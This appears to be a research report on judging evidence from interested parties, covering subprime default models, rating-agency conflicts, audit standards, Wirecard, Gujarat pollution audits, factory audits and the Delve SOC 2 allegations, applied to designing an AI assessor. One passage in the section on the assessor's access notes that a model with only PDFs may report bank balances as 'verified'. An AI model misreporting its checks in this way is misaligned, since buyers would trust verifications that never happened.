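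Rajan and colleagues tested this on US subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with poor credit histories. The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. In the 2009 draft, the researchers first examined how lenders set interest rates. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in rates in 1997, but almost half by 2006. Lenders seemed to be relying much less on anything else they knew about borrowers.

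They then fitted a default model to loans made between 1997 and 2000 and used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. It predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, and from 2003 also for those who hadn't fully documented their income and assets. A loan officer's judgment would have been most valuable for these borrowers.

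As a check, Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to the earliest loans with limited documentation and used it to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitization was still fairly low. The average error was about zero, so the method had worked while lenders' incentives stayed much the same.

House prices are the obvious alternative explanation. But the errors were already large for loans made in 2004 or earlier, and national house prices didn't fall over the two years after those loans. For later loans, Rajan and colleagues refitted the model every year and then gave it the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no real forecaster could have known:

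| Loans made in | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Refitted every year | Refitted, with future house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

The figures show how far the predicted default rate fell short, in percentage points. Refitting the model reduced the errors by about 40%, and adding future house prices removed another large part, but the model still predicted too few defaults. Even the refitted model had an unrealistic advantage, because it was fitted to the two-year record of loans made the year before, which nobody would have had yet when making the new loans.

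Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, question whether securitization is the main reason default models fail. They studied millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including loans to borrowers with good credit, and found that the models could be very inaccurate on loans from other years, even after 2008, when the kind of securitization that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. Machine learning methods failed too. They attribute the failures to changes over time in how borrowers' characteristics relate to the events that later trigger default.

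The two studies also differ on whether more data would help. Rajan and colleagues warn that using a longer history can make predictions worse because it mixes periods when lenders behaved differently. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of good and bad economic conditions generally made the standard statistical model more stable, but did little for their machine learning model, a random forest. Both could be right, because a model can learn about recessions from earlier ones, but it can't learn from past data about a change in lenders' incentives that has never happened before.

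### What this implies for a model trained on past disclosures

In the sustainability studies, companies that published detailed emissions figures often had better records, perhaps partly because it was mainly careful companies that made the effort to compile such figures. If software can now estimate the figures from industry averages, more of the careless companies will publish them. An assessor trained on reports from 2015 to 2022 would still give the figures their old weight and would rate these companies too highly, even if every estimate was honest.

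The usual way of testing a model could miss this. If developers set aside a random fifth of the old reports for testing, the model will look accurate because those reports come from the same years as the training data. Developers should instead train on earlier years and test on later ones, using outcomes that the companies didn't report themselves. They should also check whether the errors are mostly in the companies' favor and whether they are larger for companies that outsiders know little about, such as small private suppliers. Those companies are the closest equivalent to borrowers with limited documentation.

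Retraining helps, but only once outcomes are available. It takes two years to learn whether a mortgage will default within two years, and much longer to learn whether a company will keep a promise for 2035. Deploying the assessor may change what companies write, so its developers can't use old reports to reliably predict how companies will behave once they know what earns a high score. Rajan and colleagues recommend extra caution after lenders' behavior changes, until enough new data have accumulated.

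### Does reputation keep raters honest?

The main defense of the issuer-pays model is that an agency's ratings are worth buying only if investors believe them. Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, tested this on about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P. An agency that protected its clients would delay downgrades until bond investors already expected trouble. They examined how far investors anticipated downgrades and concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

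That was before the crisis. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) uses later data to show that better-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years, even among mortgage securities and CDOs. This is evidence that the ratings contained information, but not that they were calibrated. If AAA securities default 10% of the time and BBB securities 40%, the ratings rank them correctly, but an investor who expected almost no AAA defaults has still made a serious mistake.

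Bolton and colleagues' model helps explain why reputation might work in some markets and fail in others. Suppose an agency has evidence that a security is bad. If it says so, the issuer won't buy the rating. If it gives a good rating, it earns the fee but damages its reputation if the security defaults. When good and bad securities are equally common and enough investors take ratings at face value, the agency gains from inflating if

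fee > reliability of the evidence × chance that a bad security defaults × cost to reputation

Suppose a rating agency can earn a $1 million fee by inflating a security's rating, its evidence that the security is bad is right 90% of the time, and it would lose $5 million in reputation if the security defaulted. If 10% of bad securities default, as they might in a boom, the expected loss is only $450,000, so inflating the rating is profitable. If 40% default, the expected loss is $1.8 million, which is more than the fee. Reputation therefore protects investors least in good times, when more of them are also likely to trust the ratings.

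Large clients make the problem worse because the agency has more future business to lose. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals that the SEC examined, 12 banks accounted for 80% of the business. With an AI assessor, the incentive to keep clients lies with the firm that sells the assessments, which may choose the model or prompt that keeps its largest clients satisfied. If nobody compares the scores with what the clients did, the firm can expect almost no damage to its reputation.

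### Raters paid by investors

A rater paid by investors doesn't depend on the issuer for income. The best-studied one is Egan-Jones, a US agency that sells its ratings to subscribers. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared its corporate bond ratings with those of the three large agencies. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and had similar or lower accuracy, so neither way of paying was reliably better. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer sudden large downgrades, but it also reversed its rating changes more often. The market reacted more strongly to changes in the issuer-paid ratings.

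An investor who owns a bond benefits from an upgrade, and one betting against it benefits from a downgrade. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones in 2013 for falsely stating that it didn't know whether its subscribers held such positions. Regulations also require some investors to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so these investors may want a risky, high-yielding bond to have a good rating. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which is consistent with catering to those investors.

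An investor-paid rater may be more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for an issuer-paid one. Xia (2014) found in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid rater, began covering it. Competition for issuers' business seems to have made CDO ratings more lenient, but Egan-Jones wasn't competing for the issuer's fee, and its ratings gave investors something to compare with S&P's.

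Coverage by Egan-Jones may also change what companies disclose. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers volunteered more negative news after the agency began rating their companies. The effect was stronger where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate their ratings and where managers had more reason to hide bad news. A manager gains less from keeping quiet if an outsider is likely to warn investors anyway. Buyers who rely on AI assessments could try to create the same pressure by commissioning a second assessor that the suppliers neither pay nor choose, as long as it has some evidence from other sources.

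## How financial auditors rank evidence from the client

Rating agencies largely accepted the loan data they received without testing it, whereas a financial auditor's job is to test the client's figures. A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and the company pays an accounting firm to give an opinion on whether those statements contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter to readers. Most of the evidence comes from the company, so the profession has written rules on how far to trust each kind.

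The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt. ISA 500 covers evidence, and New Zealand's version, XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), follows it closely. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates audits of listed companies, and its equivalent of ISA 500 is *AS 1105*.

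### From a claim to a test

When a company reports €10 million in the bank, it makes several claims at once. AS 1105 sorts such claims, called assertions, into five categories. The last column below applies these categories to the stamping plant's accident table.

| Assertion | Bank balance | Accident table |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | The money was there on the reporting date | Every listed injury happened |
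| Completeness | No account is missing | No injury is missing |
| Valuation | The amount is right | The days lost are right |
| Rights and obligations | The company owns the money | The table covers everyone the plant answers for, including agency workers |
| Presentation | The money is really cash, not a pledged deposit | "Serious" injury means what it meant last year |

For each assertion, the auditor judges how likely a misstatement is and gathers more evidence where the risk is higher. Managers who want to look successful will tend to overstate cash and understate debts, and the two errors need different tests. An auditor can test for overstated debts by checking the debts in the company's books. This won't find debts the company left out, so the auditor also looks at unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and payments made after the year ended. Similarly, the plant's injury log can help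 show that the listed injuries happened, but an assessor looking for missing ones needs records of clinic visits, absences or compensation claims.

Under AS 1105, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, and asking the company's staff never provides enough evidence by itself. An auditor who selects specific items to test, such as those that look large or suspicious, can't project the results to the rest. An AI assessor usually has even less basis for generalizing, because the organization being assessed chose the items.

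### Four rules and their exceptions

The two standards share four general rules about reliability:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is better than evidence from inside it.
- Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained indirectly. Watching staff apply a safety check is better than asking whether they apply it.
- Original documents are better than copies and scans.
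- The company's own records are more reliable when its controls over them work, for instance when nobody can delete an injury from the log without a second person's approval.

ISA 500 adds that written evidence is more reliable than oral evidence, so minutes taken at a meeting are better evidence than someone's later account of it. It also warns that these generalizations have important exceptions. An independent source may not know the facts, and an expert hired by managers may not be objective. For published outside data, the auditor should ask whether the company has a relationship that lets it influence the source. Missing information can also count as evidence, for example when managers refuse to make a written statement the auditor requested.

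The rules can conflict. The injury log may be the most relevant document in the plant's file but also one of the least independent. In 2021 guidance, the PCAOB acknowledged this and told auditors to supplement the weaker source with more evidence.

Documents that an outsider wrote but the company handed over are harder to judge. The PCAOB added a paragraph to AS 1105 for electronic information of this kind, effective for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must then test either whether the company changed it or the controls over its handling. In an example from the PCAOB staff, vendors send PDF invoices and the company uploads them to its own archive. The company could have edited the files before the auditor saw them.

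These rules depend on how a document reached the auditor because auditors are often poor judges of whether a document is genuine. AS 1105 doesn't require them to be experts in authentication, although they must do more work if something suggests a forgery. Software has made convincing forgeries easier to make, which is another reason to give more weight to how a document arrived than to how it looks.

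### Neutrality or presumptive doubt

The reliability rules don't settle how suspicious an auditor should be at the outset. IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) defines professional skepticism as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs of misstatement, and a critical assessment of evidence. Some researchers take this to mean that the auditor should start with no assumption about whether managers are honest (the neutral view), while others think the auditor should start with some suspicion, which the evidence has to overcome (the presumptive-doubt view).

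Nelson (2009), in *A Model and Literature Review of Professional Skepticism in Auditing*, leans towards presumptive doubt. Nelson considers auditors more skeptical when their judgments and decisions reflect a higher estimate of the risk that an assertion is wrong, given what they know. By this definition an auditor can be too skeptical, and Nelson accepts that this would make the audit inefficient and too expensive.

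Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014) compared the two views in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism: Neutrality versus Presumptive Doubt*. They gave 96 auditors a case about a client and tested which of two personality questionnaires better predicted how skeptically the auditors handled it. A measure of general distrust predicted this better than a scale based on the neutral view, especially when the client's control environment was risky. This is evidence that more distrustful auditors behave more skeptically, but it doesn't show that their judgments are more accurate.

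Auditors may also have an incentive to doubt less than either view recommends. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) found that evaluators penalized auditors who investigated with good reason but found no misstatement. An AI developer that rewarded its assessor only for confirmed problems would risk creating the same incentive.

None of these studies measured how many real misstatements each stance catches, which would be hard because undetected misstatements can't be counted. A hypothetical example can still show what is at stake. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 claims are false, and a first reading of the documents turns up a warning sign in 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. The auditor can then follow up any claim, and a follow-up always reveals whether the claim is true. If missing a false claim costs 50 times as much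 as a follow-up, following up is worthwhile when the chance that the claim is false is above 2%. If a miss costs 200 times as much, the threshold is 0.5%.

| Auditor's starting belief that a claim is false | Miss costs 50: follow-ups / misses / total cost | Miss costs 200: follow-ups / misses / total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (too trusting) | 0 / 20 / 1,000 | 110 / 8 / 1,710 |
| 2% (the true rate) | 110 / 8 / 510 | 1,000 / 0 / 1,000 |
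| 10% (too suspicious) | 1,000 / 0 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 0 / 1,000 |

When a miss costs 50 units, the suspicious auditor catches everything but does about nine times as much work as the auditor who starts from the true rate, and the total cost is nearly double. When a miss costs 200 units, the auditor who starts from the true rate also checks everything. Much of the case for presumptive doubt may therefore be a case for a lower threshold for checking, since a missed fraud does far more harm than an unnecessary check. An AI assessor can keep its probability estimate separate from that threshold by giving its best estimate and letting the buyer decide how small a risk justifies a follow-up.

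Being neutral also doesn't mean starting with a 50% belief that a claim is false. If only 2% of claims are false, an auditor who started at 50% would be far more suspicious than the auditor in the bottom row.

The IAASB's revised fraud standard, ISA 240, has elements of both views. It applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2026. Auditors must design their fraud procedures without a bias towards evidence that supports managers or against evidence that contradicts them, which is a neutral rule. But the IAASB also deleted two phrases that favored trust. One required auditors to stay skeptical "notwithstanding" their past experience of managers' honesty, and the board thought even mentioning this experience might weaken skepticism. The other let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise.

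An auditor with calibrated skepticism should take a client's record of honesty into account. But that record may consist mainly of earlier audits that found nothing, and if those audits relied on the client's own documents, ten clean years are weak evidence. An AI assessor should likewise credit a good record only to the extent that someone independent checked it.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

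Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the country's main share index in 2018. It reported large profits from partner firms, mostly in Asia, that processed payments where it had no license. The commissions supposedly went into bank accounts that a trustee held for Wirecard. By the end of 2019 the accounts supposedly contained €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's total assets.

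KPMG, which Wirecard had hired to investigate press allegations, reported in April 2020 that it did not have enough evidence to verify the trustee balances. On June 18 Wirecard announced that its auditor, EY, couldn't get sufficient evidence for the €1.9 billion either, and that there were signs EY had received false balance confirmations. The confirmations named two Philippine banks, which said Wirecard was not a client. Wirecard soon conceded that the money probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency on June 25.

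The money had supposedly been in Singapore before it was in the Philippines. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that between 2016 and 2018 EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard instead of checking directly with OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held the accounts. Prosecutors in Singapore later charged a director of the trustee firm with falsifying letters about the balances.

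| Evidence | What it resembled | Why it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from the trustee | Confirmation from an independent party | The trustee acted for Wirecard and was not the bank |
| Screenshot of an account | The bank's own data | It was a copy, and it came through Wirecard or the trustee |
| Confirmation in a Philippine bank's name | A direct reply from the bank | The bank as an institution had not issued it |

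Applying the rule on direct evidence should have exposed the Singapore documents. Both standards define a confirmation as a written reply that goes directly from the third party to the auditor. ISA 505, the standard on confirmations, already required auditors to control the process by choosing whom to ask, sending the request themselves and having the reply sent straight back to them. Only OCBC could confirm what was in an OCBC account, because a letter from the trustee could confirm only what the trustee claimed.

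Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 2% chance that the money is missing. An honest company can produce a satisfactory bank confirmation 95% of the time, whether the confirmation comes through the company or directly from the bank. A dishonest company can produce a forged one 90% of the time if it handles the delivery, but only 5% of the time if the auditor contacts the bank independently. A satisfactory confirmation therefore lowers the auditor's suspicion from 2% to 1.9% if it comes through the company, and to 0.1% if it comes directly from the bank. These figures are invented, but a company able to hide this much missing money can probably also forge a confirmation.

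EY responded that Wirecard was an elaborate fraud involving several parties, and that even robust audits may not uncover collusion. This defense is partly convincing for the Philippine documents. Both banks linked forged papers to junior employees, so a request to the wrong person at a real branch could have produced a false confirmation. An auditor should therefore get the contact details from an independent source and write to the department responsible for confirmations. The defense is much weaker for Singapore, where a letter to OCBC would probably have exposed the problem years earlier. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties in its Wirecard audits for 2016 to 2018 and fined the firm €500,000.

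### What the 2026 draft would change

The rules on direct confirmation existed before Wirecard collapsed, so stricter wording alone might not have prevented the failure. Standard-setters are nevertheless tightening the rules. In August 2026 the IAASB published a draft revision of ISA 500, which is open for comment until December 15, according to IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. Australia's standard-setter summarizes the main changes in AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026):

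- Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, whereas now they only have to consider them.
- They would judge reliability by whichever of five attributes matter in the circumstances: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility.
- They would have to obtain evidence about reliability, by testing the relevant controls or in some other way.
- Information would become audit evidence only once the auditor had applied audit procedures to it.
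- A passage about accepting records and documents as genuine would disappear from ISA 200, the standard on an auditor's overall objectives.

The fourth change would also be useful for AI assessors. A PDF in the supplier's folder would count as information, and would become evidence only after the assessor had tested it.

The draft still leaves a lot to auditors' judgment. The five attributes aren't a checklist, auditors wouldn't have to consider the authenticity of every document, and the IAASB decided against adding specific documentation requirements to ISA 500. New Zealand's XRB expects the draft to lead to clearer judgments about evidence, but also to extra work on some audits and proportionately higher costs for small firms.

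One companion proposal from the IAASB would drop the requirement that auditors test the figures for every material type of transaction, balance and disclosure, however low they think the risk is. Auditors would rely more on their risk assessment, and a new step would have them stand back and ask whether they have enough evidence. This would save effort on low-risk items, but it would remove a safeguard for cases where the risk assessment is wrong. An auditor who trusts a client's managers may misjudge which figures are low-risk.

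A new US rule addresses the Wirecard problem more directly. According to WICPA's *New AICPA standard enhances audit procedures* (2026), the American Institute of CPAs, which sets standards for audits of private US companies, now requires external confirmation of cash held by third parties unless certain conditions exist. The international equivalent will take longer. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final ISA 500 for late 2027 and a revised confirmation standard for early 2028. The IAASB proposes to wait at least 18 months after approving the new ISA 500 before it applies, so auditors probably won't have to follow it before 2029.

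### Instructions for an AI assessor

How language models handle audit tasks is a question for the experiments on interested sources, but many of the auditors' rules convert easily into instructions. The first step is to record the origin and route of every item in the file. For the stamping plant's safety certificate, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who created it, and who paid | A certification firm that the plant hired |
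| Who sent it, and how | The plant, through the upload portal |
| Form | Scanned copy |
| Who could have altered it | The plant |
| What it supports | The plant had a safety system on the day of the visit |
| What it doesn't support | The accident table is complete |
| Independent check available | The certification firm's public register |

The software that receives the files should record the route by which each one arrived, because a model that inferred the route from the letterhead would have listed the Wirecard documents as coming from a bank.

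The assessor could then follow these instructions:

1. Split each important claim into assertions and note which of them each item supports.
2. Treat an outsider's document that arrived through the assessed party as unconfirmed until someone has checked it at the source. Take the contact details from somewhere other than the document.
3. Group items that come from the same origin and don't count them as independent support.
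4. Search for evidence against each claim as well as for it.
5. If two sources conflict, find out why before scoring. Don't average them.
6. Before giving a verdict, list the claims that rest only on the assessed party's account.
7. Keep "the evidence is bad" separate from "there isn't enough evidence".

Under the second instruction, the certificate still counts as evidence before anyone looks it up. It should influence the assessor more than a vague policy does, because forging a certificate is riskier than writing a vague policy. How much to discount it depends on how often certificates of that kind are forged, which a buyer can estimate by checking a random sample with the issuers.

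The last instruction follows from how auditors report. An auditor who can't obtain enough evidence, which ISA 500 calls a limitation on scope, can qualify the opinion or decline to give one without claiming that the figures are wrong. A single score from 0 to 100 can't show whether evidence is missing or points to a problem. A small supplier with few documents and a large one with contradictory documents might both get 40, although the buyer should probably ask the first for more information and investigate the second.

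Several of the strongest audit procedures require access that a model reading a file doesn't have:

| Procedure | Can the assessor do it? |
|---|---|
| Recalculate totals and compare figures for consistency | Yes, from the file alone |
| Look up a certificate or court record | Only with search tools, and only if the register is public |
| Ask a bank, insurer or clinic for confirmation | Only if it may send requests and the third party may answer |
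| Choose its own sample of injury records | Only with access to the complete records |
| Test whether the plant's controls work | Usually only with access to its systems and staff |
| Watch the presses or count stock | No, someone has to visit or install a reliable sensor |

Instructions can't make up for missing access. A model told to "verify all bank balances" when it has only PDFs can check that the balances add up and that the letters look normal, but it may then report the balances as verified. The developer should therefore have the assessor name the procedure it used for each claim, so the buyer can tell "the issuer's register lists this certificate" from "the certificate appears genuine".

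Auditors get access largely because the company needs their opinion. A bank generally won't discuss a customer's account without the customer's permission, but a company that withholds permission risks not getting a clean opinion. A supplier that uploads files to an AI assessor faces no such pressure unless the buyer creates it. The buyer could make permission to contact banks, insurers and certifiers a condition of the contract, and have the assessor record any refusal as evidence.

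## Pollution, factory and security audits arranged by the audited party

A buyer that can't inspect a supplier often accepts an outside inspector's report. The supplier usually chooses and pays the inspector, as issuers pay for credit ratings, and the inspector wants to be hired again. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists measured how much this arrangement distorted pollution audits, and then changed it for about half the plants in their study.

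### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment. Gujarat's High Court had set up the audit system in 1996 because government inspections weren't enforcing the pollution limits. Each plant with high pollution potential hired an audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the plant's wastewater and the smoke from its boiler, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

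A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for filing false reports. Despite these safeguards, everyone involved told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the regulator barely read them.

Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the samples. An assessor that knew what laboratory tests cost could have become suspicious from the price alone, without visiting a plant.

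### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for two years, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
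- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reported readings under each system with the engineers' readings, taken at the same spot soon afterwards.

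### Readings just below the limit

The limit for soot and dust from a boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit, and 7% exceeded it. Of the engineers' readings, 19% fell in that range and 59% exceeded the limit.

A single reading of 140 would have looked normal. The bunching just below the limit shows up only when someone compares many plants' reports, and even then it has innocent explanations. Plants might spend just enough on filters to comply, or officials might have set the limit at a level most plants could narrowly meet. The repeat readings ruled out both explanations, because real emissions varied widely and didn't bunch below the limit.

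The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just inside the limit than to measure. Invented data can therefore hurt unusually clean plants too, by making them look average.

The table covers all the air and water pollutants. Its last two rows are based on the assumption that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as over it.

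| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings actually within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings auditors reported as within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of all readings | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of readings over the limit that auditors reported as within it | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a report of compliance | 1.5 | 7.1 |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If an assessor gave a reading a 50% chance of being within the limit, a report of compliance should have raised that to only 61% under the old rules, but to 88% under the new ones. Under the old rules, an official audit with laboratory figures therefore provided about as much evidence as the stamping plant's claim to have a safety policy in the invented example.

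In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each of these firms with itself. Under the new rules, the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant complied, which means better auditors don't explain the improvement. An AI assessor therefore can't rely on a list of trustworthy audit firms.

### Did the plants pollute less?

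About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most. That fits how the regulator punished violations, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

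The size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old rules raise the average difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, since those plants had a history of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors who are paid more but face no checks can take the money and keep inventing figures. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even when someone repeats a few of their readings.

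The study does have evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the checks on readings, but it is weaker because neither comparison was random. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations exactly when the accuracy bonus began. Firms that had recently had a reading checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realized checks could happen there too. A buyer that copied only the random assignment, for instance, couldn't count on getting the same result.

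Even under the improved audits, roughly three plants in ten filed no report in a given year. Duflo and colleagues see signs that under the old rules the non-filers included especially dirty plants. An assessor reading only the filed reports would have missed some of the worst polluters.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. But the experiment lasted only two years, and in a permanent system the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors.

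### What factory auditors record

Brands that buy from factories abroad often send auditors to check working conditions against a code of conduct. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these audits, at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Auditors recorded fewer violations when:

- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer
- the audit team had been to that supplier before
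- the team had less experience or training
- everyone on the team was male.

The number of violations recorded in these results depends on both the factory and the auditors. A factory might have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed the problems found on the first, and a supplier that knows its factory is in good order may be more willing to pay for an audit. Differences in factory conditions are less able to explain the results for training and experience, because a factory doesn't become safer when its auditor is less experienced. The Gujarat experiment also makes it more plausible that payment affects what auditors write down.

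Suppose two garment factories have identical conditions. A trained team working for the buyer records 12 violations at the first, and an inexperienced team paid by the supplier records 7 at the second. An assessor that compares the totals will rate the second factory higher, penalizing the first for its more thorough audit.

The assessor should record who paid for the audit, the audit team's training and any earlier visits alongside each violation count. A buyer could estimate how much to adjust the counts by sending a second team to a random sample of factories soon after the first, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Using a fixed correction from the literature would be riskier, because the difference between good and bad auditors probably varies by country and type of violation. For example, untrained auditors may miss blocked fire exits at a very different rate from falsified time sheets.

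More accurate counts don't necessarily improve factories. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016), in *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, note that it isn't clear whether the codes and monitoring that companies adopt to protect their reputations can raise labor standards, and look for the conditions under which factories improve. In Gujarat, plants probably improved because the regulator had the power to shut them down.

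### What a SOC 2 report is

Software companies that hold other companies' data are also asked for outside assurance, and in the United States they usually provide a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on the company's security measures. Auditors call these measures controls. Typical controls are encrypting laptops, testing backups and removing a former employee's access. No law requires a SOC 2 report, but many large customers won't buy without one.

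A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often several months. Every report must address security, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

The company and the auditor write different parts of the report. The company describes its systems, lists its controls and signs a statement that its account is accurate. The auditor has to design the tests, report the results and write the opinion. The company hires and pays the auditor, but the opinion is worth something only if the auditor reached it independently.

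According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the work used to be slow and expensive because auditors went through the controls in detail with the company's staff. Software platforms now collect much of the evidence and supply standard policies, which can save a lot of tedious work. But a platform that also drafts the tests and results would be doing the auditor's job.

### The allegations against Delve

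Delve is a compliance startup that two MIT students founded after dropping out in 2023. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), it reached a valuation of $300 million and joined the startup accelerator Y Combinator. It promised to use AI to make companies compliant within days.

In March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to work for a former customer accused the company of faking compliance. The author, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, based much of the case on a leaked spreadsheet with links to customers' draft audit reports. By DeepDelver's count, the leak contained 494 SOC 2 drafts, including 259 of Type II. The main allegations are:

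- One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 drafts, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies in 492.
- All 259 Type II drafts had identical tests and results.
- Some drafts already contained the auditor's opinion and test results although the customer hadn't yet described its systems.
- Delve's platform offered customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, along with default risk assessments and security incidents.
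- The audit firms signed these reports without properly checking them.

Delve denies wrongdoing. In an email reproduced by DeepDelver, sent to customers after the leak in December 2025, its chief executive called the accusations false and said the customers' audit reports were valid. The chief executive also confirmed that human error had made public a document with links to draft audit reports.

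Delve published a longer response on March 20. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company called overlap between reports normal because most modern platforms let customers adopt a fixed set of controls. Delve described its templates as starting points that customers must review and finalize. AIChief's *Delve Under Fire for Fake Compliance, Customer Deception*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, quotes its statement that draft templates "are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'". DeepDelver replied that Delve was shifting the blame to its customers.

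### What is established so far

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. The Tech reports that Y Combinator quietly dropped Delve, and WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action, but neither the accelerator's decision nor the lawsuit establishes what happened.

The auditing profession has addressed the general problem without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes guidance from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) to the accountants who review other firms' work. Under this guidance, engagements don't meet professional standards if the firm's reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because it didn't adapt them to each client. The leaked drafts seem to fit this description if they match what the auditors finally signed.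 Whether they match is one of the most important open questions.

DeepDelver claims that final reports keep the standard wording of their drafts, and found that one customer's final report differed from its draft only in the auditor's digital signature. Anyone with access to the final reports could check this. The claim that auditors never looked at the evidence would be harder to verify, since an auditor could do the tests and still leave the standard wording in place.

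DeepDelver is also an interested source, an unhappy former customer that says its company used the platform's prepared evidence. An assessor should heavily discount what DeepDelver says about people's motives. The text counts deserve more weight because the files are public and a false count would be easy to expose.

### Which similarities are suspicious

Delve's defense explains some of the overlap well. If 400 companies adopt the same list of controls, their reports will all contain the same sentence about security software whether or not the auditors did their job, so the repetition is almost no evidence either way. The defense explains matching test results much less well, because those should depend on what happened at each company.

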